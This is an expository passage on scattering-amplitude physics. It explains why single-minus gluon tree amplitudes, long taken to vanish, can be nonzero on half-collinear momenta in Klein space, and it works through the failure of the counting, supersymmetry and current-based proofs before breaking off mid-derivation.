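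Witten gave a more geometrical argument in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space* (2003). A Fourier transform in one of each gluon's two spinors takes the amplitude to twistor space. Witten conjectured that an amplitude is nonzero there only if all the gluons lie on a curve whose degree depends on the number of minus gluons and of loops. For tree amplitudes with two minus gluons, the curve is a straight line. With one minus gluon, the degree is zero, so the curve shrinks to a point and all the gluons must have the same spinor $\lambda$. Witten took this to be impossible for a non-trivial scattering process and concluded that the amplitude must vanish for $n\ge4$. His condition that all the $\lambda_i$ coincide defines the half-collinear regime.

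### How reviews and textbooks put it

Most accounts state that these amplitudes are zero and put no condition on the momenta. Mangano and Parke prove it twice, once by supersymmetry and once by a counting argument. The lectures *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently* give it as $A_n^{\text{tree}}(1^\pm,2^+,\ldots,n^+)=0$. *String-Based Perturbative Methods for Gauge Theories* uses it to demonstrate the power of spinor methods, which evaluate infinitely many diagrams "in one swoop". Badger and colleagues list the single-minus case as the second of three classes in a section called "Vanishing tree amplitudes". *A Tale of Two Loops* (2017) and *Scattering Amplitudes in the Yang-Mills sector of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2023) are equally brief, and the latter credits the result to Parke and Taylor.

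Several authors mention the three-gluon exception, though usually not beside the theorem. In his 2011 review, Dixon writes that amplitudes with at most one minus gluon "vanish by supersymmetry Ward identities", and in the next subsection he gives the nonzero three-gluon amplitude at complex momenta. Elvang and Huang conclude that a nonzero amplitude needs at least two minus gluons. They add "except for n = 3" only to the corresponding statement about plus gluons. Witten mentions that discussions of Yang–Mills amplitudes often omit the three-gluon case because it is degenerate.

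Nützi and Reiterer (2018), in *Scattering amplitudes in YM and GR as minimal model brackets*, do restrict the momenta. They construct tree amplitudes rigorously and prove that they are independent of the gauge, but their definition applies only where every internal line is off shell, since a propagator is otherwise infinite. Their remark that some helicity configurations are "identically zero" can therefore refer only to momenta where the amplitude is defined.

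Some of the wording changed after the February 2026 preprint. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes*, from August 2026, states that all-plus and single-minus amplitudes vanish "for generic kinematics". It cites Mangano and Parke, and Dixon's lectures, which give the theorem without that qualifier. It then adds that the all-plus amplitude vanishes for all momenta in four dimensions. Miller's calculation is consistent with this distinction, because his gauge has no all-plus tree diagrams that could become singular, whereas single-minus diagrams exist and have to cancel. Miller's notes, also from August 2026, prove that the single-minus amplitudes vanish and then note that the currents are singular if all angle brackets are zero.

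The older texts stated the relevant restriction when defining polarisation vectors, but did not include it as a condition of the theorem. The definition uses a reference momentum, which must not be parallel to the gluon's own momentum, as Dixon's 2011 review says. The omission was harmless for collider physics because the exceptional momenta do not occur in ordinary spacetime.

### What the zero was good for

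The theorem saved a great deal of work. Predicting how often gluons scatter in a collider requires the squared amplitude summed over all helicities. Different helicity configurations do not interfere, so one can square each amplitude separately and add the results. For $n$ gluons there are $2^n$ configurations, and the theorem and its mirror image, with plus and minus exchanged, eliminate $2n+2$ of them.

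| Gluons in total | Helicity configurations | Zero at tree level | Given by the Parke–Taylor formula or its mirror image | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 64 | 14 | 30 | 20 |
| 7 | 128 | 16 | 42 | 70 |

For four and five gluons nothing is left over, so the theorem and the Parke–Taylor formula together give the complete tree-level answer. With $s=s_{12}$, $t=s_{23}$ and $u=s_{13}$, the four-gluon result that Mangano and Parke derive, summed over helicities and colours, fits on one line:

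$$4g^4N^2(N^2-1)\,\frac{(s^4+t^4+u^4)(s^2+t^2+u^2)}{s^2t^2u^2}.$$

The fourth powers come from the choice of the two minus gluons. For example, $s^4$ comes from the configurations in which the minus gluons are 1 and 2 or 3 and 4. Single-minus configurations contribute nothing. The remaining fraction comes from the sum over the six colour orders. With six or more gluons, there are also amplitudes with at least three gluons of each helicity, which require longer formulas.

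The zero also explains why the Parke–Taylor formula is so short. Suppose that the total momentum $P$ of three or more neighbouring gluons, with at least three others remaining, approaches $P^2=0$. A tree amplitude can then have a pole, near which it becomes a product of two smaller amplitudes divided by $P^2$. The gluon connecting them is plus in one factor and minus in the other, so if the original amplitude has two minus gluons, the two factors have three in total. Each factor has at least four gluons and vanishes unless at least two of them are minus. One factor is therefore always zero, and the pole is absent. As *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently* explains, this is why MHV amplitudes have singularities only where two neighbouring gluons become parallel. Physicists also use the zero in loop calculations, where tree amplitudes are building blocks.

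## What is the half-collinear regime, and why can it not occur in ordinary spacetime?

Every proof that the single-minus amplitude vanishes relies on certain angle brackets being nonzero. In the half-collinear regime all of them are zero,

$$\langle ij\rangle=0\qquad\text{for all } i,j\in\{1,\ldots,n\},$$

while the square brackets $[ij]$ can take any values that momentum conservation allows. In this regime every $\lambda_i$ is a multiple of one spinor $\lambda$. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, write $\lambda_i=c_i\lambda$ with numbers $c_i$, which gives

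$$p_i=\lambda\,(c_i\tilde\lambda_i).$$

The regime is called "half-collinear" because only one of each gluon's two spinors is proportional to the corresponding spinors of the other gluons. If the $\tilde\lambda_i$ were proportional as well, the momenta would be parallel, or collinear.

Because the momenta share the factor $\lambda$, they add up to zero exactly when the vectors $c_i\tilde\lambda_i$ do. Rescaling the spinors makes every $c_i$ equal to 1, and momentum conservation becomes

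$$\tilde\lambda_1+\tilde\lambda_2+\cdots+\tilde\lambda_n=0 .$$

If the spinors are real, this equation describes a closed polygon in a plane, with the vectors $\tilde\lambda_i$ as its sides. Any closed polygon with $n$ sides gives a half-collinear set of momenta. Up to a sign, $[ij]$ is the area of the parallelogram with sides $\tilde\lambda_i$ and $\tilde\lambda_j$, so it vanishes only if the two vectors are parallel.

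The momenta also lie in a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of spacetime made up of all products of the fixed spinor $\lambda$ with an arbitrary second spinor. The dot product of any two vectors in this plane contains the factor $\langle\lambda\lambda\rangle=0$, so every vector in the plane has zero square and any two are orthogonal, even if they point in different directions. The total momentum of any group of gluons lies in the same plane, so it also has zero square. Each internal line of a tree diagram carries such a total, so the denominator of every propagator $1/p^2$ vanishes.

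### Why one time direction is not enough

In Minkowski space, the ordinary flat spacetime with one time and three space directions, each $\tilde\lambda$ of a real momentum is the complex conjugate of $\lambda$ up to a sign, so the angle and square brackets vanish together. When all the $\lambda_i$ are multiples of one spinor $\lambda$, all the $\tilde\lambda_i$ are multiples of its conjugate $\bar\lambda$, and every momentum is a multiple of $\lambda\bar\lambda$. The gluons therefore all move along one line, and the polygon collapses to a segment.

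The same conclusion follows without spinors. Suppose two real massless momenta $p_1$ and $p_2$, with energies $E_1$ and $E_2$, satisfy $p_1\cdot p_2=0$. The vector $E_2p_1-E_1p_2$ has energy component $E_2E_1-E_1E_2=0$. Its square is also zero, because $p_1^2$, $p_2^2$ and $p_1\cdot p_2$ are all zero. The square of a vector with no energy component is minus the squared length of its spatial part, so the spatial part is zero too. Therefore $E_2p_1=E_1p_2$, and the momenta are parallel.

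This argument fails with a second time direction, because cancelling one time component leaves the other, which can balance the spatial part. A spacetime with no time direction would not help, since a real vector whose square is zero must then be the zero vector. The half-collinear condition also makes sense for complex momenta, but for real momenta it requires two time directions.

### Klein space

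Klein space is flat four-dimensional spacetime with two time directions and two space directions. Melton, Sharma and Strominger (2023), in *Celestial Leaf Amplitudes*, write its metric as

$$ds^2=-(dX^0)^2-(dX^1)^2+(dX^2)^2+(dX^3)^2 .$$

The name honours the mathematician Felix Klein, who pioneered the study of such spaces in his Erlangen Program (Atanasov, Ball and colleagues, 2021, *(2,2) Scattering and the Celestial Torus*).

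To see what happens to the spinors, start with the momentum matrix for Minkowski space and turn one space direction into a time direction by replacing $p_y$ with $ip_w$, where $p_w$ is real. The matrix and its determinant become

$$p=\begin{pmatrix}E+p_z & p_x+p_w\\ p_x-p_w & E-p_z\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det p=E^2+p_w^2-p_x^2-p_z^2 .$$

The energy $E$ and the new component $p_w$ enter the determinant with the same sign because both are time components. All four entries of the matrix are now real. If the determinant is zero, the matrix is the product of a real column $\lambda$ and a real row $\tilde\lambda$, which are independent of each other.

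The symmetries of Klein space act on $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ independently. Its counterpart of the Lorentz group consists of two copies of SL(2,ℝ), the group of real $2\times2$ matrices with determinant 1, with one copy acting on $\lambda$ and the other on $\tilde\lambda$. Changing the sign of both matrices gives the same spacetime transformation. In Minkowski space, a single complex matrix acts on $\lambda$ and its conjugate acts on $\tilde\lambda$.

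Physicists use Klein space as a tool for calculation, without supposing that the world has two time directions. Witten explains in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space* that this usually works because perturbative amplitudes are holomorphic functions of the momenta, so the choice of signature is largely irrelevant and one can use whichever is easiest. *Celestial Amplitudes as AdS-Witten Diagrams* (2022) observes that anyone who varies $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ independently, as modern treatments of amplitudes do, is already working in Klein space, at least implicitly.

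Atanasov and colleagues compare Klein space with Euclidean space, the more traditional alternative to Minkowski space. Particles can be on shell in Klein space but not in Euclidean space, where calculations have to start from off-shell processes. Three massless particles can also scatter in Klein space without all moving in parallel, and self-duality, the condition behind self-dual Yang–Mills theory, is a real equation there. Klein space appealed to Witten because $\tilde\lambda$ is real, which makes the transform to twistor space an ordinary Fourier transform.

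Klein space does not distinguish past from future. A half-turn in the plane of its two time directions turns a massless particle's positive energy into negative energy, which no rotation or boost can do in Minkowski space. Whether a particle is incoming or outgoing therefore depends on the frame. The region that light rays reach at infinity is also a single connected piece, whereas Minkowski space has separate past and future pieces. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that one cannot define an S-matrix, the usual table of amplitudes from incoming to outgoing states, in Klein space. Instead there is an "S-vector", which gives the amplitude for a collection of particles to scatter into nothing. The all-outgoing convention, a matter of convenience in Minkowski space, fits this naturally.

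### Coordinates and the null circle

In Klein space the coordinate $z_i$ in $\lambda_i=(1,z_i)$ is a real number. For the second spinor of each gluon, Guevara and colleagues add two more real numbers, $\omega_i$ and $\tilde z_i$:

$$\tilde\lambda_i=\omega_i(1,\tilde z_i).$$

Up to a sign that depends on convention, the square bracket is then

$$[ij]=\omega_i\omega_j(\tilde z_i-\tilde z_j).$$

Since $\langle ij\rangle$ is the difference of $z_i$ and $z_j$, the half-collinear regime is the set of momenta for which all the $z_i$ are equal. The $\omega_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ remain free, apart from the two equations left over from momentum conservation:

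$$\sum_i\omega_i=0,\qquad \sum_i\omega_i\tilde z_i=0 .$$

There is also a geometrical picture. The directions of light rays in Minkowski space form a sphere, like the night sky, which physicists call the celestial sphere. In Klein space, a massless momentum satisfies

$$E^2+p_w^2=p_x^2+p_z^2 ,$$

so its time part and its space part are two-component vectors of equal length. Two angles fix its direction, $\psi$ for the time part and $\varphi$ for the space part. Each runs around a full circle, so the directions form a torus, the celestial torus.

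Melton and colleagues use half the sum and half the difference of $\psi$ and $\varphi$ as coordinates on the torus. The tangents of these coordinates are $z$ and $\tilde z$ (which they write as $\bar z$). A tangent does not change when its angle increases by 180°, so a momentum and its negative have the same $z$ and $\tilde z$, and only the sign of $\omega$ tells them apart. The torus divides into two halves, one for each sign. *Celestial amplitudes in an ambidextrous basis* (2022) treats these halves as analogues of the future and past celestial spheres. This gives "incoming" and "outgoing" a formal meaning, but only after one has chosen where to divide the torus.

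The torus has a natural metric, $-d\psi^2+d\varphi^2$, with one time direction and one space direction. Its light rays are the curves along which $\psi$ and $\varphi$ change at the same rate, in the same or opposite directions, and each closes into a circle. These circles form two families, one with constant $z$ and the other with constant $\tilde z$. In the half-collinear regime, the directions of all $n$ gluons lie on a single circle of constant $z$, which Guevara and colleagues call a null circle.

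Other papers have since used the same condition. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) apply it to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, and find that their single-minus amplitudes are localised on a null line at the boundary of Klein space. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) imposes it on gluon momenta at the boundary of anti-de Sitter space, a spacetime with constant negative curvature.

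### Four gluons as an example

Momenta in this regime can look ordinary, as this example with small whole numbers shows. All four gluons have the spinor $\lambda=(1,0)$, so $z=0$ for each, and their second spinors are listed below. The last two columns come from the momentum matrix for Klein space.

| Gluon | $\tilde\lambda$ | $\omega$ | $\tilde z$ | Time part $(E,p_w)$ | Space part $(p_z,p_x)$ |
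|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(-3,-4)$ | $-3$ | $4/3$ | $(-3/2,-2)$ | $(-3/2,-2)$ |
| 2 | $(1,0)$ | $1$ | $0$ | $(1/2,0)$ | $(1/2,0)$ |
| 3 | $(1,1)$ | $1$ | $1$ | $(1/2,1/2)$ | $(1/2,1/2)$ |
| 4 | $(1,3)$ | $1$ | $3$ | $(1/2,3/2)$ | $(1/2,3/2)$ |

The first components of the $\tilde\lambda_i$ add up to $-3+1+1+1=0$ and the second to $-4+0+1+3=0$, so momentum is conserved. All the angle brackets vanish because the four $\lambda$ are identical. The square brackets are

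$$[12]=4,\quad[13]=1,\quad[14]=-5,\quad[23]=1,\quad[24]=3,\quad[34]=2 .$$

None of them is zero. As a check, momentum conservation requires $[12]+[13]+[14]=0$, and indeed $4+1-5=0$.

The table also shows how four momenta can be orthogonal to each other without being parallel. Each gluon's time part equals its space part, and the two parts enter the dot product with opposite signs, so they cancel for any two momenta. The directions still differ. On the celestial torus, each gluon has $\psi = \varphi$, with a value of 0° for gluon 2, 45° for gluon 3, about 72° for gluon 4 and about 233° for gluon 1, and the four points lie on one null circle.

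Gluon 1 has negative $\omega$ and the others have positive $\omega$, so in this frame one gluon comes in and three go out. By momentum conservation, $\tilde z_1$ is the average of the other three $\tilde z$ values, weighted by $\omega$. Here the weights are equal, so $\tilde z_1$ is the average of 0, 1 and 3, which is 4/3.

### How special these momenta are

Momentum conservation enters an amplitude as a factor $\delta^4(p_1+\cdots+p_n)$, which most formulas leave unwritten. The delta function $\delta(x)$ is zero except at $x=0$, yet its integral across that point is not zero. The factor contains four of them, one for each component of momentum. In the coordinates of the preprint, single-minus amplitudes have a longer factor:

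$$\prod_{a=2}^{n}\delta(z_1-z_a)\;\delta^2\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\lambda_i\right).$$

The product contains $n-1$ delta functions, which make all the $z_i$ equal. Once they are equal, only two components of momentum conservation remain to impose, and the last factor does that. The total is $n+1$ delta functions against the usual four, so the half-collinear regime imposes $n-3$ conditions beyond momentum conservation. (For the four gluons in the table, the stripped amplitude, the number that multiplies these delta functions apart from a conventional phase, equals 1.)

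It may seem odd that $n-1$ equations amount to only $n-3$ new conditions. Momentum conservation supplies the other two. Suppose that $\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_{n-2}$ are already proportional to each other, which takes $n-3$ equations. Taking the angle bracket of $\lambda_1$ with the sum of all the momenta removes those gluons and leaves

$$\langle1,n-1\rangle\,\tilde\lambda_{n-1}+\langle1\,n\rangle\,\tilde\lambda_n=0 .$$

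If $\tilde\lambda_{n-1}$ and $\tilde\lambda_n$ are not parallel, the sum can vanish only if both coefficients do. The spinors $\lambda_{n-1}$ and $\lambda_n$ are then parallel to the other $\lambda_i$. For four gluons, the single condition $\langle12\rangle=0$ therefore puts all the momenta in the half-collinear regime, provided that $[34]\neq0$.

Counting free parameters gives the same answer. Each massless momentum has three parameters, so $n$ of them have $3n-4$ after momentum conservation removes four. A half-collinear configuration has one common $z$, $n$ values of $\omega$ and $n$ values of $\tilde z$, subject to two equations, which leaves $2n-1$ free parameters.

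| Gluons | Parameters with momentum conserved | Parameters in the half-collinear regime | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 14 | 11 | 3 |

For four gluons, the regime is a surface one dimension lower than the space of allowed momenta, like a sheet in ordinary space. Each additional gluon increases this difference in dimension by one. With three gluons there is no extra condition, which explains why physicists knew about the three-gluon case long before the regime had a name.

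### The three-gluon exception

For three gluons, momentum conservation makes $\langle ij\rangle[ij]$ zero for every pair, so in each pair either the $\lambda$ spinors are proportional or the $\tilde\lambda$ spinors are. Since there are three pairs and only two kinds of spinor, the same kind must be proportional in at least two pairs. Any two pairs share a gluon, so all three spinors of that kind are proportional. Hence either all three angle brackets vanish or all three square brackets do.

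The single-minus amplitude $[23]^3/([12][31])$ applies when the angle brackets vanish. If the square brackets go to zero instead, its numerator vanishes faster than its denominator, so the amplitude is zero. The amplitude with two minus gluons and one plus gluon behaves the opposite way.

A short calculation connects this familiar formula with the delta functions of the preprint. For $\lambda_i=(1,z_i)$, momentum conservation requires both $\sum\tilde\lambda_i=0$ and $\sum z_i\tilde\lambda_i=0$. The first equation lets one eliminate $\tilde\lambda_1$ from the second, which becomes

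$$(z_2-z_1)\tilde\lambda_2+(z_3-z_1)\tilde\lambda_3=0 .$$

When $[23]\neq0$, the only solution is $z_1=z_2=z_3$, and changing variables in the delta functions gives, up to a constant,

$$\delta^4(p_1+p_2+p_3)=\frac{1}{|[23]|}\,\delta(z_1-z_2)\,\delta(z_1-z_3)\,\delta^2(\tilde\lambda_1+\tilde\lambda_2+\tilde\lambda_3).$$

Because the three $\tilde\lambda_i$ add up to zero, $[12]$, $[23]$ and $[31]$ are equal, and the amplitude $[23]^3/([12][31])$ reduces to $[23]$. Multiplying it by the right-hand side gives the four delta functions times $[23]/|[23]|$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The textbook three-gluon amplitude therefore has the form that Guevara and colleagues propose for any number of gluons, with $\delta(\langle12\rangle)\delta(\langle13\rangle)$ implicit in momentum conservation.

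The exception disappears for real momenta in Minkowski space. Witten points out that the three momenta are then parallel, and that both the amplitude and the phase space (the volume of final states one would sum over) vanish. In *Missing Corner in the Sky*, Chang and Ma (2022) distinguish solutions to momentum conservation where the three particles are parallel from those where one particle has zero energy. When the particles include a photon, gluon or graviton, the parallel solutions contribute nothing because of the structure of the three-particle vertex. The zero-energy solutions do contribute to celestial amplitudes, which describe particles spread over all energies. Chang and Ma remark that most authors avoid the problem by moving to Klein space, whose signature Chang and Ma call unphysical.

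In 2023, Melton and colleagues had also studied the mirror-image amplitude in Klein space, which has two minus gluons and one plus gluon. They divided Klein space into two regions, according to whether the squared distance from the origin is positive or negative, and found that their contributions cancel at generic angles. The cancellation is incomplete where the directions of the gluons lie on a common light ray of the celestial torus, and a term with delta functions remains. Strominger, who co-wrote that work, later co-wrote the February 2026 preprint.

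Although the three-gluon amplitudes have no support on generic real momenta in Minkowski space, they have long been the starting point of the recursion relation of Britto, Cachazo, Feng and Witten, which is used to calculate tree amplitudes for real collisions. Brandhuber and colleagues cite this history as a reason to take the new amplitudes seriously, even though these are also nonzero only outside ordinary kinematics. The precedent shows that an amplitude can be useful without being directly measurable, but it does not by itself show that the amplitudes with four or more gluons have a similar role.

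### What physicists had noticed before 2026

In 2003 Witten came close to the half-collinear regime for any number of gluons. In his twistor-space conjecture, the curve on which the gluons must lie has degree

$$d=q-1+l ,$$

where $q$ is the number of minus gluons and $l$ the number of loops. An all-plus tree amplitude would need a curve of degree $-1$, which does not exist. A single-minus tree amplitude has $q=1$ and $l=0$, which gives degree zero, so all the gluons sit at one point. The coordinates of that point are $(\lambda,\mu)$, where $\mu$ replaces $\tilde\lambda$ through the Fourier transform.

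A point of twistor space corresponds to the plane of spacetime positions $x$ that satisfy $\mu_{\dot a}+x_{a\dot a}\lambda^a=0$. Moving within this plane changes $x$ by a product of $\lambda$ with an arbitrary second spinor. The momenta of half-collinear gluons can have exactly these directions, so the plane corresponding to Witten's point is parallel to the plane of orthogonal momenta described earlier.

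Witten ruled out this configuration for four or more gluons because $p_i\cdot p_j$ is zero for every pair. He called that "impossible for a non-trivial scattering amplitude", arguing that such amplitudes depend on nontrivial values of $p_i\cdot p_j$. In the preprint, too, this is where the amplitude could be nonzero. But Witten assumed that a function of momenta has nothing left to depend on when all the dot products vanish. In Klein space the square brackets remain, and the new amplitudes depend on the signs of these brackets and of sums of them. Witten was working in Klein space in that part of his paper, and it allows the momenta he ruled out.

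In the three-gluon case, he could not confirm by a direct Fourier transform that the amplitude is concentrated at a point of real twistor space, and he wrote that he did not know why the problem arose only in that case. Guevara and colleagues credit him with observing that single-minus tree amplitudes are supported at a point in twistor space.

Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, had also come across these momenta. In a comment OpenAI published with its announcement of 13 February 2026, he said he had been curious about the physics of "these highly degenerate scattering processes" since he first ran into them about fifteen years earlier. He did not say in what context he had met them or whether he had calculated an amplitude at the time. He singled out the simplicity of the expressions in the new work.

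## Where exactly do the arguments for zero fail?

Each proof divides by an angle bracket, sometimes implicitly, so none applies to half-collinear momenta, where the angle brackets are zero. The amplitude could still vanish there, because some other proof might work. Finding out requires adding up the diagrams for these momenta and checking whether the sum is zero.

### Counting: the convenient polarisation vectors are infinite

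The counting argument uses $\lambda_1$ as the reference spinor of every plus gluon, which puts $\langle1a\rangle$ in the denominator of the polarisation vector of plus gluon $a$. Guevara and colleagues point out that the argument fails if any $\langle1a\rangle$ is zero, because that polarisation vector is then infinite and the choice of reference spinor is not allowed. On half-collinear momenta, $\langle1a\rangle$ is zero for every plus gluon. They find the same obstruction for gravity in their graviton paper.

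An allowed choice does not make every term vanish. The plus gluons can still share a reference spinor $\lambda_s$, provided that it is not proportional to the common spinor $\lambda$. The products $\epsilon_j^+\cdot\epsilon_k^+$ are then zero as before, but those with the minus gluon are

$$\epsilon_1^-\cdot\epsilon_k^+=\frac{\langle1s\rangle[rk]}{[r1]\langle sk\rangle},$$

and $\langle1s\rangle$ is now nonzero. Choosing $\tilde\lambda_r=\tilde\lambda_2$ removes the product with gluon 2, but no choice removes all of them unless the $\tilde\lambda_k$ are parallel. Terms with $n-2$ momenta and one factor $\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_k$ therefore survive, and the count allows exactly such terms.

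With four gluons one can work out what survives. Normalise the spinors so that all the $\lambda_i$ are equal, and take $\tilde\lambda_r=\tilde\lambda_2$. In the diagram where gluons 1 and 2 join, the numerator $X\cdot Y$ of the earlier calculation becomes

$$4(\epsilon_2\cdot p_1)\big((\epsilon_4\cdot p_3)(\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_3)-(\epsilon_3\cdot p_4)(\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_4)\big)=2[34]\big([23]+[24]\big)=2[12][34].$$

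The last step uses momentum conservation. In the same way, the diagram where gluons 2 and 3 join has the numerator $2[23][41]$. The diagram with the four-gluon vertex is still zero, because each of its terms contains a product of two plus polarisation vectors. For the four gluons in the earlier table of small whole numbers, the two numerators are 16 and 10, and both propagators are infinite because $s_{12}=s_{23}=0$. The sum of diagrams therefore has two infinite terms, and its total is undefined without a rule for handling them.

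### Supersymmetry: two equations become one

The supersymmetry argument starts from

$$\langle q1\rangle\,A_n(\Lambda_1^-,\Lambda_2^+,g_3^+,\ldots)=\langle q2\rangle\,A_n(g_1^-,g_2^+,g_3^+,\ldots),$$

where the spinor of $q$ is arbitrary. For generic momenta this amounts to two independent equations, one from setting $q$ to $\lambda_1$ and one from setting it to $\lambda_2$, which together make both amplitudes zero.

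On half-collinear momenta $\lambda_1=c_1\lambda$ and $\lambda_2=c_2\lambda$, so $\langle q1\rangle$ and $\langle q2\rangle$ are $c_1$ and $c_2$ times the same number $\langle q\lambda\rangle$. Setting $q$ to $\lambda_1$ now makes both sides zero and gives no information. Every other choice gives the same single equation,

$$c_1\,A_n(\Lambda_1^-,\Lambda_2^+,g_3^+,\ldots)=c_2\,A_n(g_1^-,g_2^+,g_3^+,\ldots).$$

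Supersymmetry still relates the two amplitudes but no longer forces either to be zero. This is a deduction from the identity; Guevara and colleagues explain the loophole only for the counting argument.

The deduction agrees with the supersymmetric version of the amplitude that Brandhuber and colleagues constructed in March 2026. They work in the theory with the most supersymmetry, where each gluon has both gluinos and scalars as partners. Conservation of supermomentum, the supersymmetric counterpart of momentum, normally imposes eight conditions. On half-collinear momenta all the $\lambda_i$ are proportional, so only four of the eight are independent. When the spinors are normalised so that every $c_i=1$, the amplitudes for gluons, gluinos and scalars are all equal, as the single equation requires for $c_1=c_2$. Their construction assumes supersymmetry, so the agreement shows that a nonzero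 amplitude is compatible with supersymmetry but is not separate evidence that the amplitude is nonzero.

### Currents: zero times infinity

In the calculation with Berends–Giele currents, the amplitude for $n$ plus gluons and one minus gluon is proportional to

$$P^2J(1,\ldots,n)=\frac{P^2}{\langle\alpha1\rangle\,\langle12\rangle\langle23\rangle\cdots\langle n-1,n\rangle\,\langle\alpha n\rangle},$$

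which vanishes with $P^2$ if the denominator does not. On half-collinear momenta $n-1$ brackets in the denominator vanish too. Miller points out that the current is then singular, so the factor of $P^2$ no longer settles the answer.

Multiplying every bracket $\langle ij\rangle$ between plus gluons by a small number $t$ multiplies $P^2$, the sum of the products $\langle ij\rangle[ij]$, by $t$ and the current by $t^{1-n}$. Their product therefore changes by a factor of $t^{2-n}$. For two plus gluons this factor is 1, so the product stays finite and gives the familiar three-gluon amplitude. For three or more, the product stays zero if $P^2=0$ throughout and otherwise grows without bound as $t\to 0$, so no ordinary function can describe it at the limiting point.

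The formula for the current also conceals a division: already for two gluons, the numerator $[12]$ cancels against the propagator. But a propagator is properly $1/(p^2+i\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that goes to zero at the end of the calculation. With this term included, the cancellation gives

$$\frac{[12]}{\langle12\rangle[12]+i\epsilon}=\frac{1}{\langle12\rangle+i\epsilon/[12]} .$$

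In the limit, the sign of $[12]$ determines the sign of the imaginary term, and the size of $[12]$ does not matter. The usual formula for the current omits the sign of $[12]$, which makes no difference as long as $\langle12\rangle$ is not zero.

The later proof by induction, using the recursion relation of Britto, Cachazo, Feng and Witten, breaks down in a similar place. That method shifts the momenta by a complex parameter and adds up contributions from the isolated parameter values at which a propagator becomes infinite. Brandhuber and colleagues observe that on half-collinear momenta the denominators of the shifted propagators vanish for every value of the parameter, so there are no isolated poles to contribute. The method also drops the $i\epsilon$ from the start.

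### What the imaginary term leaves behind

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of $1/(x+i\epsilon)$ by $x-i\epsilon$ separates the real and imaginary parts:

$$\frac{1}{x+i\epsilon}=\frac{x}{x^2+\epsilon^2}-\frac{i\epsilon}{x^2+\epsilon^2}.$$

The real part is close to $1/x$ except within a distance of about $\epsilon$ from zero, where it goes to zero instead of diverging. In an integral, the large positive values just to the right of zero cancel the large negative values just to the left. As $\epsilon \to 0$, the real part tends to the principal value $\mathrm{PV}\,\frac1x$.

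The imaginary part is a narrow peak of height $1/\epsilon$ and width of order $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the peak disappears at every fixed $x\neq0$, but the area under $\epsilon/(x^2+\epsilon^2)$ is always $\pi$. The limit is therefore a delta function. Guevara and colleagues normalise their delta function so that its integral is $2\pi$ instead of the usual 1, which saves writing many factors of $2\pi$. With their convention, used from here on,

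$$\frac{1}{x+i\epsilon}=\mathrm{PV}\,\frac1x-\frac i2\,\delta(x).$$

(With the usual normalisation the coefficient would be $-i\pi$.)

At generic momenta no propagator has a vanishing denominator, so the delta functions are zero and one can ignore the $i\epsilon$. Brandhuber and colleagues emphasise that delta-function terms are a general feature of tree amplitudes. In Klein space the MHV amplitudes also have them on half-collinear momenta, but they are easy to overlook beside the Parke–Taylor formula. In a single-minus amplitude the ordinary part cancels, so only delta-function terms can remain.

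### Two terms that cancel almost everywhere

Guevara and colleagues start from an identity with two terms. Let $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ be real numbers with

$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2=0 .$$

If neither $b_1$ nor $b_2$ is zero, then

$$\frac{a_1}{b_2}+\frac{a_2}{b_1}=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}{b_1b_2}=0 .$$

With the $i\epsilon$ included and a delta function to impose the condition, the same sum becomes

$$\delta(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)\left(\frac{a_2}{b_1+i\epsilon}+\frac{a_1}{b_2+i\epsilon}\right)=-\frac i2\big(\mathrm{sg}\,a_1+\mathrm{sg}\,a_2\big)\,\delta(b_1)\,\delta(b_2),$$

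where $\mathrm{sg}\,a$ is the sign of $a$, either $+1$ or $-1$.

The case $a_1=a_2=1$ shows what happens. The condition is then $b_2=-b_1$, and the bracket equals

$$\frac{1}{-b_1+i\epsilon}+\frac{1}{b_1+i\epsilon}=-\frac{2i\epsilon}{b_1^2+\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.01$ this is about $-0.02i$ at $b_1=1$ but $-200i$ at $b_1=0$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the cancellation at $b_1=1$ improves and the peak at $b_1=0$ grows, while the integral over $b_1$ stays at $-2\pi i$. In the limit the sum is $-i\,\delta(b_1)$, in agreement with the identity.

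For general $a_1$ and $a_2$, we insert the formula for $1/(x+i\epsilon)$ in both terms. The principal values cancel for the same reason the original fractions do. The term with $a_1$ in the numerator leaves $-\frac i2a_1\,\delta(b_2)\,\delta(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)$. The first delta function sets $b_2=0$, so the second reduces to $\delta(a_1b_1)=\delta(b_1)/|a_1|$, and $a_1/|a_1|$ is the sign of $a_1$. The other term gives the sign of $a_2$ in the same way. If the two signs are opposite, the delta functions also cancel and the sum is zero.

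### The four-gluon amplitude

The two surviving four-gluon diagrams have exactly this form. With spinors normalised to $\lambda_i=(1,z_i)$, and leaving out the common factor of 2, their sum is

$$\frac{[12][34]}{s_{12}+i\epsilon}+\frac{[23][41]}{s_{23}+i\epsilon}.$$

In the gauge that Miller uses for the currents, these numerators are exact for all momenta and not just for half-collinear ones. To apply the identity, set

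$$a_1=[23][41],\quad b_1=s_{12},\qquad a_2=[12][34],\quad b_2=s_{23}.$$

Then $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$ is $[12][23]$ times the combination $\langle12\rangle[41]+\langle23\rangle[34]$, which momentum conservation sets to zero. For generic momenta the two diagrams therefore cancel, as the theorem requires. With the $i\epsilon$ kept, the identity gives

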